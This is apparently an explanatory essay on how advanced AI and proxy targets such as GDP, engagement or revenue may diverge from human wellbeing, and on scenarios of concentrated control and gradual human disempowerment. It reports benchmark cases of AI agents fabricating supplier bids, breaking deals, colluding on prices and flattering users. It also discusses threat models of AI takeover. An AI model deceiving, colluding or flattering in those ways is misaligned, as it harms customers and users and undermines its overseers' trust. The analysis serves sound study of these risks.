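# Advanced AI, Shared Flourishing and Concentrated Control: Long-Run Pathways and the Measurement of Wellbeing

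## The question and the terms it needs

Advanced AI could make economies, companies and governments much better at reaching whatever goals they have. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about where that leads in the long run. Some expect an abundance that most people share, while others fear a lasting order in which a few people, or the AI systems, hold the power and everyone else lives badly or has no say. A related dispute is about how to measure success. Governments judge theirs largely by economic output, and critics argue that as AI becomes more capable, it matters more whether output is the right goal.

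*CoffeeBench* (2026), a test in a simulated coffee market, shows the problem on a small scale. Researchers put AI agents (programs that take long series of actions on their own towards a goal) in charge of coffee-roasting companies. In one version, they told the agents that the board had set a revenue target of $20,000 and would replace any agent that missed it. Revenue was "the only metric used for evaluation and survival decisions", so profit, costs and the balance sheet did not count, and the agents were free to choose how to reach the target. No model had reached $20,000 in revenue in 30-day runs without a target.

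The system here is optimising revenue rather than profit. A roaster could reach $20,000 by selling every bag at a loss, and the target doesn't measure whether anyone enjoys the coffee. The board chose the target and the agent picks the means, while customers and suppliers have no say in either. What the system optimises and who decides can vary independently. For example, ten thousand coffee drinkers who owned the company together might vote for the same revenue target, and a sole owner might tell the agent to look after the customers instead.

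Some evidence suggests that the target changes behaviour even without a threat. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports 3,600 trials in which eight language models judged ambiguous signs of a safety problem. An instruction to maximise profitability made their judgments more permissive by 6.8 percentage points, even though it warned against both overlooking serious risks and raising needless alarm. An equally forceful instruction to pursue safety produced no comparable shift. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the shift came from which goal the models were given rather than how forcefully it was stated.

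Larger departures appear in a test by Andon Labs, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and handle the ordering, pricing and haggling, as described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In an earlier round, the instruction was simply to end the year with as much money in the bank as possible, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 later set a record on the test while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). When three models ran competing machines and could email one another, they began to coordinate prices. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated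 vending competition* (2026). A money target does not always lead to misconduct, however. *CoffeeBench* reports none when agents simply maximised net income without the threat of replacement, and no agent messaged its rival.

### Four societies

Societies also have targets, though people seldom write them out as instructions. The table crosses the two questions. Its lower row describes concentrated control, in which a small group can decide society's course even if everyone else resists.

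| | The target is wealth | The target is wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Control is broad | Governments win or lose free elections on growth. AI doubles output within a decade. Loneliness and insecurity spread, and no minister has to answer for them. | Ministers in an elected government defend their budgets by the effect on people's lives. Some of AI's gains go into shorter hours and better care, and output grows more slowly than it could. |
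| Control is concentrated | A ruling group owns the AI that does most of the work and polices the streets. It maximises its own revenue and spends on everyone else what it takes to keep them quiet. | A small group commands the AI and sincerely uses it to make lives go well. Housing and medicine are excellent. Nobody can remove the group or alter its idea of a good life. |

A democracy can pursue output rather than wellbeing, and an autocracy can be benevolent, although people tend to assume that democracy goes with wellbeing and autocracy with plunder. The first combination is easy to imagine. *The future of AI*, a scenario study by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives an extreme example of the second. In one of its endings, AI systems take over the world and leave part of the Earth to humans, who are healthy and comfortable but not allowed to leave. CFG calls this a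 "benevolent dictatorship". Life loses its purpose, births collapse, and by 2196 only 220 million people remain. CFG wrote that ending to be bleak, and a benevolent autocracy would not have to deprive people of purpose.

The columns overlap, since wealth pays for a great deal of wellbeing. *Counting What Counts* (2026), from the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, credits growth with helping to lengthen lives and lower infant mortality, though it also argues for looking past output. The rows and columns also affect each other. A ruler who pursues wellbeing this year can drop it the next, and no one can object, so a person who cares only about wellbeing still has a reason to care who holds control. A defender of benevolent autocracy can answer that electorates make mistakes too, and that a ruler with good information and good intentions might make fewer. That reply has some force for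 any single decision but less over a century, because every successor would also have to be good.

### The terms

Optimisation means searching for and choosing the actions that score highest on some target. Programs, firms and states can all do this, and a market can do it without anyone in it having the target in mind. The target is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of the thing they value. For example, a company may pursue clicks on its website in place of benefit to its users. Once people aim at a measure, it tends to stop being a good one, a problem usually called Goodhart's law.

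Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or goods such as friendship and knowledge. Surveys often measure life satisfaction, which is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. This rating is one measure of wellbeing rather than a definition of it.

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period. Only final goods and services count because their prices already include what went into them, as the price of a loaf includes the flour the baker bought. GDP does not measure who receives the goods and services or whether they benefit anyone.

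Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. A society's trajectory is its long-run course, including who decides and what they pursue. In the table, a trajectory is a path between cells and may pass through several. Lock-in happens when some feature of society, such as its rulers or its values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

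A dystopia is a lasting future in which people survive but most lives go badly or most people have no say. By this definition, a lasting benevolent autocracy is a dystopia even if its subjects are contented. Anyone who thinks only wellbeing matters will reject the second condition, and forecasts cannot settle that disagreement because it is about values.

Extinction differs from dystopia because it leaves nobody to suffer or recover. CFG's enclaves are a dystopia for as long as people live in them, but they would end in extinction if births kept falling. Ordinary bad government differs from dystopia in duration. A tyranny can be as cruel as any imagined future and still end when the ruler dies, the army changes sides or the money runs out. It is a dystopia only if it has little or no chance of ending in such ways. Much of the worry about AI is that it might remove that chance, for instance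 by doing the work of soldiers and officials who could otherwise refuse orders.

### Where the question comes from

The hopeful version is nearly a century old. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during a slump, Keynes (1930) used the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it a temporary phase and predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He based this partly on compound interest, since capital that grows by 2 per cent a year grows more than sevenfold in a century. Humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to live well once it no longer had to struggle for subsistence. He suggested a fifteen-hour working week to soften the change.

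Keynes found the love of money disgusting, yet he made the best case for pursuing wealth first and wellbeing later. He wrote that avarice must remain a god for at least another hundred years, because only avarice and its companions could lead humanity out of economic necessity. His argument depends on the gains reaching most people and on societies being able to turn from wealth to wellbeing later. The first condition has held only in part. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that most of the productivity gains since then have gone to the well-off.

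GDP grew out of the same depression. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette, who wanted more federal spending but lacked the figures to direct it, had the US Senate order a report on national income, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). The economist Simon Kuznets led the work. His *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934) added up the market value of everything the country produced in a year and subtracted the materials and equipment used up in producing it. By this measure national income fell by 53 per cent between 1929 and 1932. The total did not show how unevenly different kinds of income fell. In the basic industries where Kuznets could separate the two, wages fell by 60 per cent and salaries by 41, while property incomes across the economy fell by only 30.

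Kuznets knew how much the figure depended on what he chose to count. He left out unpaid work in the family and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which was about $2.7 billion in 1930 and is included in GDP today. He also warned against treating national income as a measure of welfare. In a passage that appears in Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, he wrote that a nation with twice the income of another is not necessarily twice as well off. In his best-known phrase, a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income".

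In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi turned that warning into recommendations. Its report called on statisticians to shift their emphasis from measuring production to measuring people's wellbeing, and to assess whether that wellbeing could last. Stiglitz later sat on the UN group that in May 2026 called it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone.

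The philosopher Nick Bostrom approached the problem through the question of control. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he pointed out that evolution keeps whatever leaves the most copies, whether or not it is valuable. Play, humour and love have survived so far in part because they helped our ancestors, or at least did not hinder them too much. If minds come to run on computers and can copy and edit themselves, those that remove everything except productive work may outcompete the rest. Consciousness may disappear too if it turns out to be a disadvantage. Output would then keep rising while the beings who could benefit from it disappeared, without anyone having chosen this outcome.

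Bostrom presented this as a possibility, without claiming that it was likely. His remedy was a "singleton", a single agency at the top of the world order that could limit competition. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. The argument complicates the upper row of the table. Many people have broad control if they can agree on a course, but rivals who cannot agree may have no control at all, because competition then determines the target.

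### Where AI stands in December 2026

These were speculative concerns when Keynes and Bostrom wrote. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI. Companies are deploying language models in the kind of operational role that *The Profit Alignment Problem* tested. The measured economic effect is still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Conventional measures may miss some of the effect because, as the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP notes, they struggle to capture digital services that people use for free. But if the large effects are still to come, companies and governments are choosing the targets and owners of these systems before the systems generate most of the income, when the choice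 is probably easier than it will be later.

### What scenarios can and cannot show

No one has data on a society with AGI, so much of the writing about the long run consists of scenarios. A scenario analysis fixes some assumptions and works out what would follow. CFG's study starts from two main variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings.

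The paired endings are the most instructive part. In the scenario that CFG calls "Plateau", progress slows, and one company bets on a last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, and AI becomes a cheap and widely shared tool. If it succeeds, capable open models spread, someone removes their safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The institutions are the same in both endings, and the outcome depends on a technical fact that nobody in the story knew beforehand. A policymaker can look for measures that help in both, such as better cyber defences.

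Scenarios also show which assumptions to watch. In "Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026 and agents still lose track of long tasks. That has not happened, so this route to a gentle outcome is closed, at least on CFG's timetable. Keynes's essay also shows which assumptions mattered. He assumed no important wars and no important growth in population, but both occurred over the following century. His forecast of abundance depended less on those assumptions than he thought. He never listed the assumption that his forecast of leisure needed, about who would receive the gains.

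A scenario does not show how likely it is to happen. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story needs ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance. CFG describes its projections of computing power and research automation as directional rather than precise. Its ten endings do not each have a one-in-ten chance, and the team picked its scenarios partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking.

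## How optimising a stand-in measure parts from what people value

People use proxies because the things they care about are hard to measure. A school wants its pupils to understand mathematics, but it can't observe understanding directly, so it sets a test. Scores track understanding fairly well as long as little depends on them. If the school starts to pay teachers by their pupils' scores, teachers will drill the questions that usually come up, and scores will rise faster than understanding.

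The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper about British monetary policy. He wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular version of Goodhart's law is broader, and it does not specify why a measure fails or how much harm follows, both of which vary a great deal.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2018) illustrates all four using height as a proxy for basketball skill.

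Regressional failure is the mildest kind, and no one can avoid it. Height helps in basketball, but it is only part of what makes a good player, so a coach who picks the tallest people will also pick some who are tall but clumsy. A random seven-footer would probably lose to the best professional, who by MIRI's account stood only 6 feet 3 inches. Picking the top scorer on a measure is still the right bet, but the score will tend to overstate that person's ability. If a score is the sum of ability and an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a candidate who scores ten points above average will on average be only five points above average in ability.

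Extremal failure happens when the proxy goes beyond the range where people have seen it work. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Causal failure comes from mistaking a correlation for a cause, like someone who takes up basketball to grow taller. Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. If scouts select players by height, players will lie about it. Manheim and Garrabrant also give the example, which may be a legend, of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

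The remedy depends on the mechanism. A more accurate ruler helps against honest error but does little against a player who stands on tiptoe.

The damage from error also depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that only a very weak form of Goodhart's law holds. If very large errors are common enough (formally, if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. For example, if a company ranks its sales staff by recorded sales, and a misplaced decimal point can multiply a figure by a hundred, most of the people at the top of the list will be there because of typing errors.

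### A measure that leaves something out

A perfectly accurate measure can still fail if it omits something people value. Suppose a town values two goods, a and b, such as income and time with friends. The value of any combination is √a + √b, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Resources are limited, so a + b cannot exceed 10. The town's manager measures only a.

At the start, a and b are both 2, and value is 2.83. The town is using only 4 of its 10 units, so the manager can raise a to 8 without reducing b, and value rises to 4.24. All 10 units are then in use, so every further unit of a has to be taken from b. At a = 10 and b = 0, the measure is at its highest, but value has fallen to 3.16.

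| a (measured) | b (unmeasured) | Value as √a + √b | Value as ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |

For most of this period the manager both looks and is competent. Three quarters of the rise in a made people better off, and anyone who compared the measure with people's lives during that time would have concluded that the measure worked. Even at the end the town is better off than it was at the start, though it is worse off than it was at a = 8 or would have been with an even split, which would have given 4.47.

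The last column uses logarithms instead of square roots, which suits a good that people cannot do without. Once b drops below about 0.42, the town is worse off than at the start, and its losses grow without limit as b approaches zero, because the logarithm of b falls without limit. How much harm a narrow target can cause therefore depends on whether the neglected good is a pleasant extra or a necessity.

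### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. Their model has a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system that changes the world according to a proxy. It makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Every attribute uses up resources, so more of one leaves less room for the others.
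- The proxy includes only some of the attributes. It is continuous, rises with each attribute it includes, and never changes.
- The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as resources allow, or grows without limit.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact, meaning closed and bounded.)
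- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

Whatever method the system uses, it will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

To prove this, we take the feasible state with the highest proxy score among those with at least the named utility. Lowering the omitted attribute slightly frees some resources, and spending them on an attribute that the proxy includes raises the score. So the highest possible score lies outside that set of states, and a system that keeps raising the score has to leave the set. The town fits the theorem if we count each good by its logarithm, because the logarithm of b has no minimum. With square roots, the damage stops when b reaches zero.

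Real economies break several of these assumptions. Governments change their targets, and nobody has pushed GDP as high as it could go. Laws set minimum levels for some things a market would leave out, such as safety at work. Technology also raises the resource limit. If the limit rose from 10 to 20 in the square-root town, a manager who cut b to zero would still deliver 4.47, as much as the best use of the original 10. With logarithms, no amount of growth could make up for b falling to zero.

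The most important difference may be that omitted goods often help produce the measured ones. An employer who ruins workers' health loses output, so the pursuit of output protects their health to some degree. The theorem's model excludes this effect because an extra unit of health always uses resources and never adds any. In a real economy, the protection lasts as long as production needs healthy workers.

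A newer paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), gives further support by proving that any error in specifying a proxy, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy. But this result is also limited, because the catastrophic proxy in the proof is contrived. According to the paper, the most natural proxies will probably serve people well if they meet a strict enough condition. Researchers need data to find out how far a proxy in actual use has drifted from its goal.

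### Evidence from feeds and chatbots

Social media provides some of the best data, because a feed optimises an explicit proxy and researchers can ask users what they think of the result. In 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would, for example, reply, repost or linger. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recorded the feeds of 806 people in the United States that February. They shuffled together the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed, then asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

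Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Users rated the tweets it selected slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. The selected tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and they left users feeling worse about those opponents. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the study measured effects at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether they last.

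In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 715 Americans in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring. Users' values correlated positively (0.30) with those in posts from accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with those the algorithm promoted from among these posts. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and a replication found it slightly positive for Republicans.

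The researchers suspect that replies are responsible. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, and people often reply to posts they object to, so the algorithm may rank a post higher because people objected to it. This explanation is plausible, but the engagement data came from only 149 participants, and the study did not test it causally.

Ranking posts by what users say they want is an obvious remedy, though it still relies on a proxy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by the users' own ratings, partisanship and hostility fell, almost entirely because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found more encouraging results among young adults who curated their own news feeds. Their exposure to opposing views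 stayed at a similar level, and their feeds had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly generated feeds did.

Chatbots can win approval by agreeing with whoever is talking to them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. One group discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views. Other groups had a neutral chatbot, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on the same model.

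People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. But their mood was no worse, and they spent just as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, though the team had preregistered it. The team also chose topics on which flattery was likely to do harm, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use.

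In a separate study by the same team, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that chooses its chatbot by asking which one users want to keep talking to would therefore choose the sycophantic one, even if nobody at the company wanted customers to enjoy their friends less.

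Developers also build proxies into training. They often train a chatbot to score highly on a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this can go wrong. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot will then write longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, its models were too weak to manipulate their scores on purpose, but later systems might do so. Claude Opus 5 did not need to tamper with its score in the vending-machine test, because the score counted money but not honesty.

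### Whether a society optimises anything

Twitter's algorithm has a formula that engineers can read and change, whereas a market or a state has no such formula. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) nevertheless write in *Optimising for Flourishing* that modern economies optimise what they measure, and they want investors and governments to calculate a "Return on Flourishing". The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* makes a similar claim about GDP and clicks.

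This claim is too strong if taken literally. Britain and the United States had industrialised long before Kuznets added up America's national income in 1934, so growth did not depend on the statistic. Governments also regularly give up output, for example for public holidays and nature reserves. They answer to several groups that want different things, and GDP is one of many figures that ministers consider.

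The claim holds in a weaker sense, because competition keeps whatever scores well and removes the rest. Firms that lose money close, so the surviving firms tend to be profitable, whatever their founders hoped to achieve. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* extends the point to every competitive social system, arguing that whatever measure decides who wins becomes a target for the competitors. Universities, for example, hire researchers largely by their publications. They would prefer to know whether a candidate's findings will replicate, but that information arrives years too late, so researchers compete to publish. Measures that are quick and easy enough to settle a contest leave things out.

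People disagree about whether schools, markets and algorithms share one underlying mechanism, and *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) raises the question for fields as far apart as economics and ecology. A practical test is to block the easiest route to a high score and see whether the system finds another, as a strong optimiser would. Large companies often do this when a government closes a tax loophole. Whole countries do it much less reliably because their parts have conflicting aims. The analogy with machines therefore works best for firms and agencies whose survival depends on a single measure, and AI could make them much better at raising it. How much freedom competition leaves them to pursue anything else is a separate question.

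### Corrections and their speed

Defenders of markets and democracy have a good reply, which is that societies have many ways to correct a bad proxy that a theorem about one fixed proxy doesn't account for. Prices are the most impressive of these. When the town has a = 8 and b = 2, an extra unit of b is worth twice as much to people as an extra unit of a. If businesses can sell b, someone will make money by selling more of it. That opportunity lasts until a and b both equal 5, which is the best the town can do, so competition gets the town there without anyone measuring wellbeing.

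Prices work less well when one person's purchase affects everyone else. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments, with real money at stake, on how much college students would accept or pay to leave TikTok and Instagram. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the working paper, TikTok users wanted $59 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks if everyone else stayed. They would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to deactivate. By this measure, 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist. Each student has a good reason to stay while the others do, so usage can be high even when most users wish the product did not exist, and a better app from a competitor would not give them what they want.

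A legal minimum can help by stopping b from falling below a certain level, which removes one of the theorem's conditions. Voters can replace the target altogether through elections. Both remedies depend on people noticing the problem, and both introduce new proxies. A government has a reason to time its spending to boost the economy before an election if voters judge it by that year's economy, and to manipulate wellbeing statistics if they judge it by those.

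Corrections also have to arrive in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model to let the person watch the results and set a new proxy at regular intervals, made up of whichever attributes matter most at that moment. They proved that each round leaves the person better off if the system takes from the omitted attributes only to add to the measured ones, and if it changes the world little enough between reviews for people to react.

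Suppose the town's manager can move one unit a month. A council that reviews the target every three months finds a = 5 and b = 2 at its first meeting and tells the manager to raise b instead. Three months later, both are at 5. A council that meets every eight months finds a = 10 and b = 0. If AI lets the manager move ten units a month, even the council that meets every three months is too late and finds a = 10 and b = 0.

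Many real institutions resemble the slower council. A platform can change its ranking overnight, while most democracies hold national elections every four or five years. Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds for their study in autumn 2024 and published the finding in August 2026. Wellbeing also changes slowly, and *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) lists the mismatch with fast cycles of AI optimisation among the main obstacles to designing AI for wellbeing. If a feed makes people lonelier over ten years, a two-week comparison of two versions will probably miss the effect. The Gradient argues that many institutions are unlikely to adapt as quickly as companies deploy AI, and that algorithmic feeds have already damaged the news as a source of shared facts.

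Some corrections are fast. Customers can leave a bad restaurant the same evening, and a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot within days. Delay is most dangerous when the harm builds up unnoticed or is hard to undo. Friends who have drifted apart, for example, may not reconnect after a council changes its target. The council also needs the power to make the change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee depends on the system leaving people free to revise its proxy, and councillors may never change the target for a manager who pays for their election campaigns.

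## How people could lose influence without anyone intending it

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors asked what would happen once employers no longer needed healthy workers, and governments and other institutions no longer needed people either. They concluded that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society even if AI improves without any sudden leap and no AI system tries to seize power. Their argument comes down to five premises:

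1. Economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people's labour, taxes, military service and attention.
2. AI will become able to supply almost everything that these systems need from people.
3. Competition rewards the companies, governments and creators that replace people with AI, and it punishes those that hold back.
4. Once a system no longer needs people, little keeps it in line with their interests, so it drifts.
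5. As people lose influence over one system, they also lose their means of correcting the others, so the drift becomes very hard to reverse.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about correction, because surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

### The economy, culture and the state

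People influence an economy through the work they agree to do and what they buy. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims handlers with AI and cuts its premiums. Its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Managers then come under the same pressure, because a company that takes a week to make a decision loses to one whose AI can make it in a minute. Nobody involved wants people to lose control of insurance, but no clerks remain to object when a claim is unfairly rejected. The former clerks also have less money to spend, so other businesses have less reason to cater to them.

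Cultural ideas have so far depended on people to survive and spread, so a sect that persuades its members to stop eating dies out with them. With some terrible exceptions, this has kept cultures within a range where people can live and work. AI systems can now write songs, news and sermons. If they also come to choose what spreads and to learn from one another's work, an idea could thrive even if it harms everyone who adopts it.

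Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that democracy spread because of competition rather than moral enlightenment, since countries whose people had schooling and a say in government fought better and produced more. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and AI does the policing and the paperwork, a government gains less by educating its citizens and risks less by ignoring them. Ministers might still sign laws that AI systems draft, explain and carry out.

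### How one loss leads to another

A problem in one of these systems would matter less if the other two could correct it. For example, if a popular AI companion left its users isolated today, customers could cancel, journalists could investigate, and parliament could pass a law.

Suppose the same product is sold in a country where most people have lost their jobs. Households live on a state benefit funded by a tax on AI companies, so a law that shrinks the companies also shrinks the benefit. Newspapers have lost the subscribers who funded their investigations, and many voters ask the companion itself what to think of the bill. Parliament can still pass the bill, but each source of pressure to do so is weaker.

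Solving one problem can also make people more dependent in another way. A generous benefit prevents poverty, but it makes people rely on the state to keep paying it. Savings and shares also depend on the state, because they hold their value only while it enforces property rights. That is already true today, but people who lose their savings can now rebuild them by working, which they could not do if nobody wanted their labour.

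### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people no longer steer society, though they may be very rich. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot secure what they need.

Suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 2,000, while the share that serves people's own purposes falls from 80 per cent to 10. People then get 200 instead of 80. They live much better, but nine tenths of the economy does things they did not choose. If their share falls to 2 per cent, they get 40, which is half their original amount and may not be enough to live on. They could also run short of necessities if AI companies outbid them for land and electricity.

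GDP has risen twentyfold in both cases. It includes investment as well as consumption, so a new data centre adds to it just as a new hospital does. GDP could therefore grow strongly for decades in an economy where machines mostly built machines for other machines.

### Selection against what makes life worthwhile

Bostrom's argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* is older, and it is more general because it applies even to agents that never depended on people. It requires that agents, which could be AI systems, uploaded human minds or companies, differ from one another and that their copies or imitators inherit the differences. Whatever makes life worthwhile has to take time or other resources, as when one agent plays while a rival works, and this has to affect which agents grow. The argument also requires that no one can limit the competition.

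Bostrom considered the objection that evolution gave people music and humour in the first place. He suggested that such displays may have evolved because they are hard to fake, so a good joke is evidence of a good brain. But minds that could inspect one another directly would not need that evidence, and joking would only waste effort.

A group can be outcompeted without dying out, as Bostrom also recognised. Suppose two groups each own half of the world's wealth. One reinvests all it can and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other spends more on music and holidays and grows by 4 per cent. After a century the second group is about 50 times richer, but it owns only 28 per cent of the total. After five centuries it owns less than 1 per cent. This is relative disempowerment, and it becomes absolute only if the faster-growing group can take or buy up what the slower one needs to live.

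Bostrom's remedy, the singleton, would change what competition rewards. For example, it could tax agents that give up everything except work. It would have to be stronger than every competitor, since anyone who escaped the rules would outgrow those who obeyed them. That strength would also give anyone who wanted lasting power an obvious reason to try to control it. If only a few states and companies matter, a treaty that they can enforce on one another might achieve the same result with less danger.

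### How well the premises hold up

The historical premise is too simple. People gain influence when others need something from them that they are free to withhold. Slave economies depended completely on the labour of people who had no say in them, so being needed is not enough. Once people have won rights, those rights can outlast the need for a while. Many governments, for example, look after pensioners, who produce little. Nobody knows how long those rights would last if almost the entire population were in the pensioners' position, with no working children to vote alongside them.

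The premise about AI's abilities can hold even if AI does not take every job. Customers may still want human nurses, and the law may still require human judges. But a strike by judges would give everyone else little bargaining power.

The best objection is to the premise about competition. In rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that competition will push companies to replace workers, but he does not see why it would push them to let AI keep the proceeds. An owner can let AI run a business without oversight and still collect the profits. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, those wages could fall to the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to make more of them, and people could tax whatever was left. On this view, the owners will keep their influence even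 though most people may well lose theirs.

Davidson therefore asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also lose power. If their AI is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what they want, truthful assistants could warn them, and these leaders are few enough to strike a deal. He guesses that all humans losing power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

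Defenders of the argument reply that leaders already serve the institutions they nominally run. A chief executive who put human control ahead of growth might soon be replaced. They also point out that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in the rates. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because British kings lost power through open conflict. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II fled the country.

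Davidson makes the stronger case about the people at the top. But he finds the opposing argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while owners keep theirs, without the owners plotting anything.

Davidson also offers the best version of the case that everyone loses influence. Suppose about twenty companies in several rival blocs develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who hand the most control to AI get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as the idea that whatever AI does with resources is probably fine. People who insist on honest AI start fewer companies and own less each year. This could happen without any AI seeking power, but only if AI remained slightly misaligned for years. Davidson doubts that it would while millions of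 AI systems were working on alignment.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, takes the common-sense position that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People probably will keep these formal powers. The argument for drift of the state concerns what the powers depend on, such as officials who will carry out an unwelcome election result and voters who get their information from sources other than the companies they want to regulate.

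Davidson argues similarly that even if AI produces all culture, people with money will decide what sells, and they will copy those who visibly flourish. But culture also shapes what people want, so someone who grew up on AI-made entertainment will judge it by tastes that it helped to form.

He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with the help of better AI than we have now. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because governments have had decades of warning and good advice and their response still falls well short.

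### What the scenarios leave out

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attacks the argument from sociology. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* together with a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms add up to a collapse. Both, he argues, describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He names these missing links:

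- Negative feedback. The scenarios contain loops that make the harm worse and none that slow it down.
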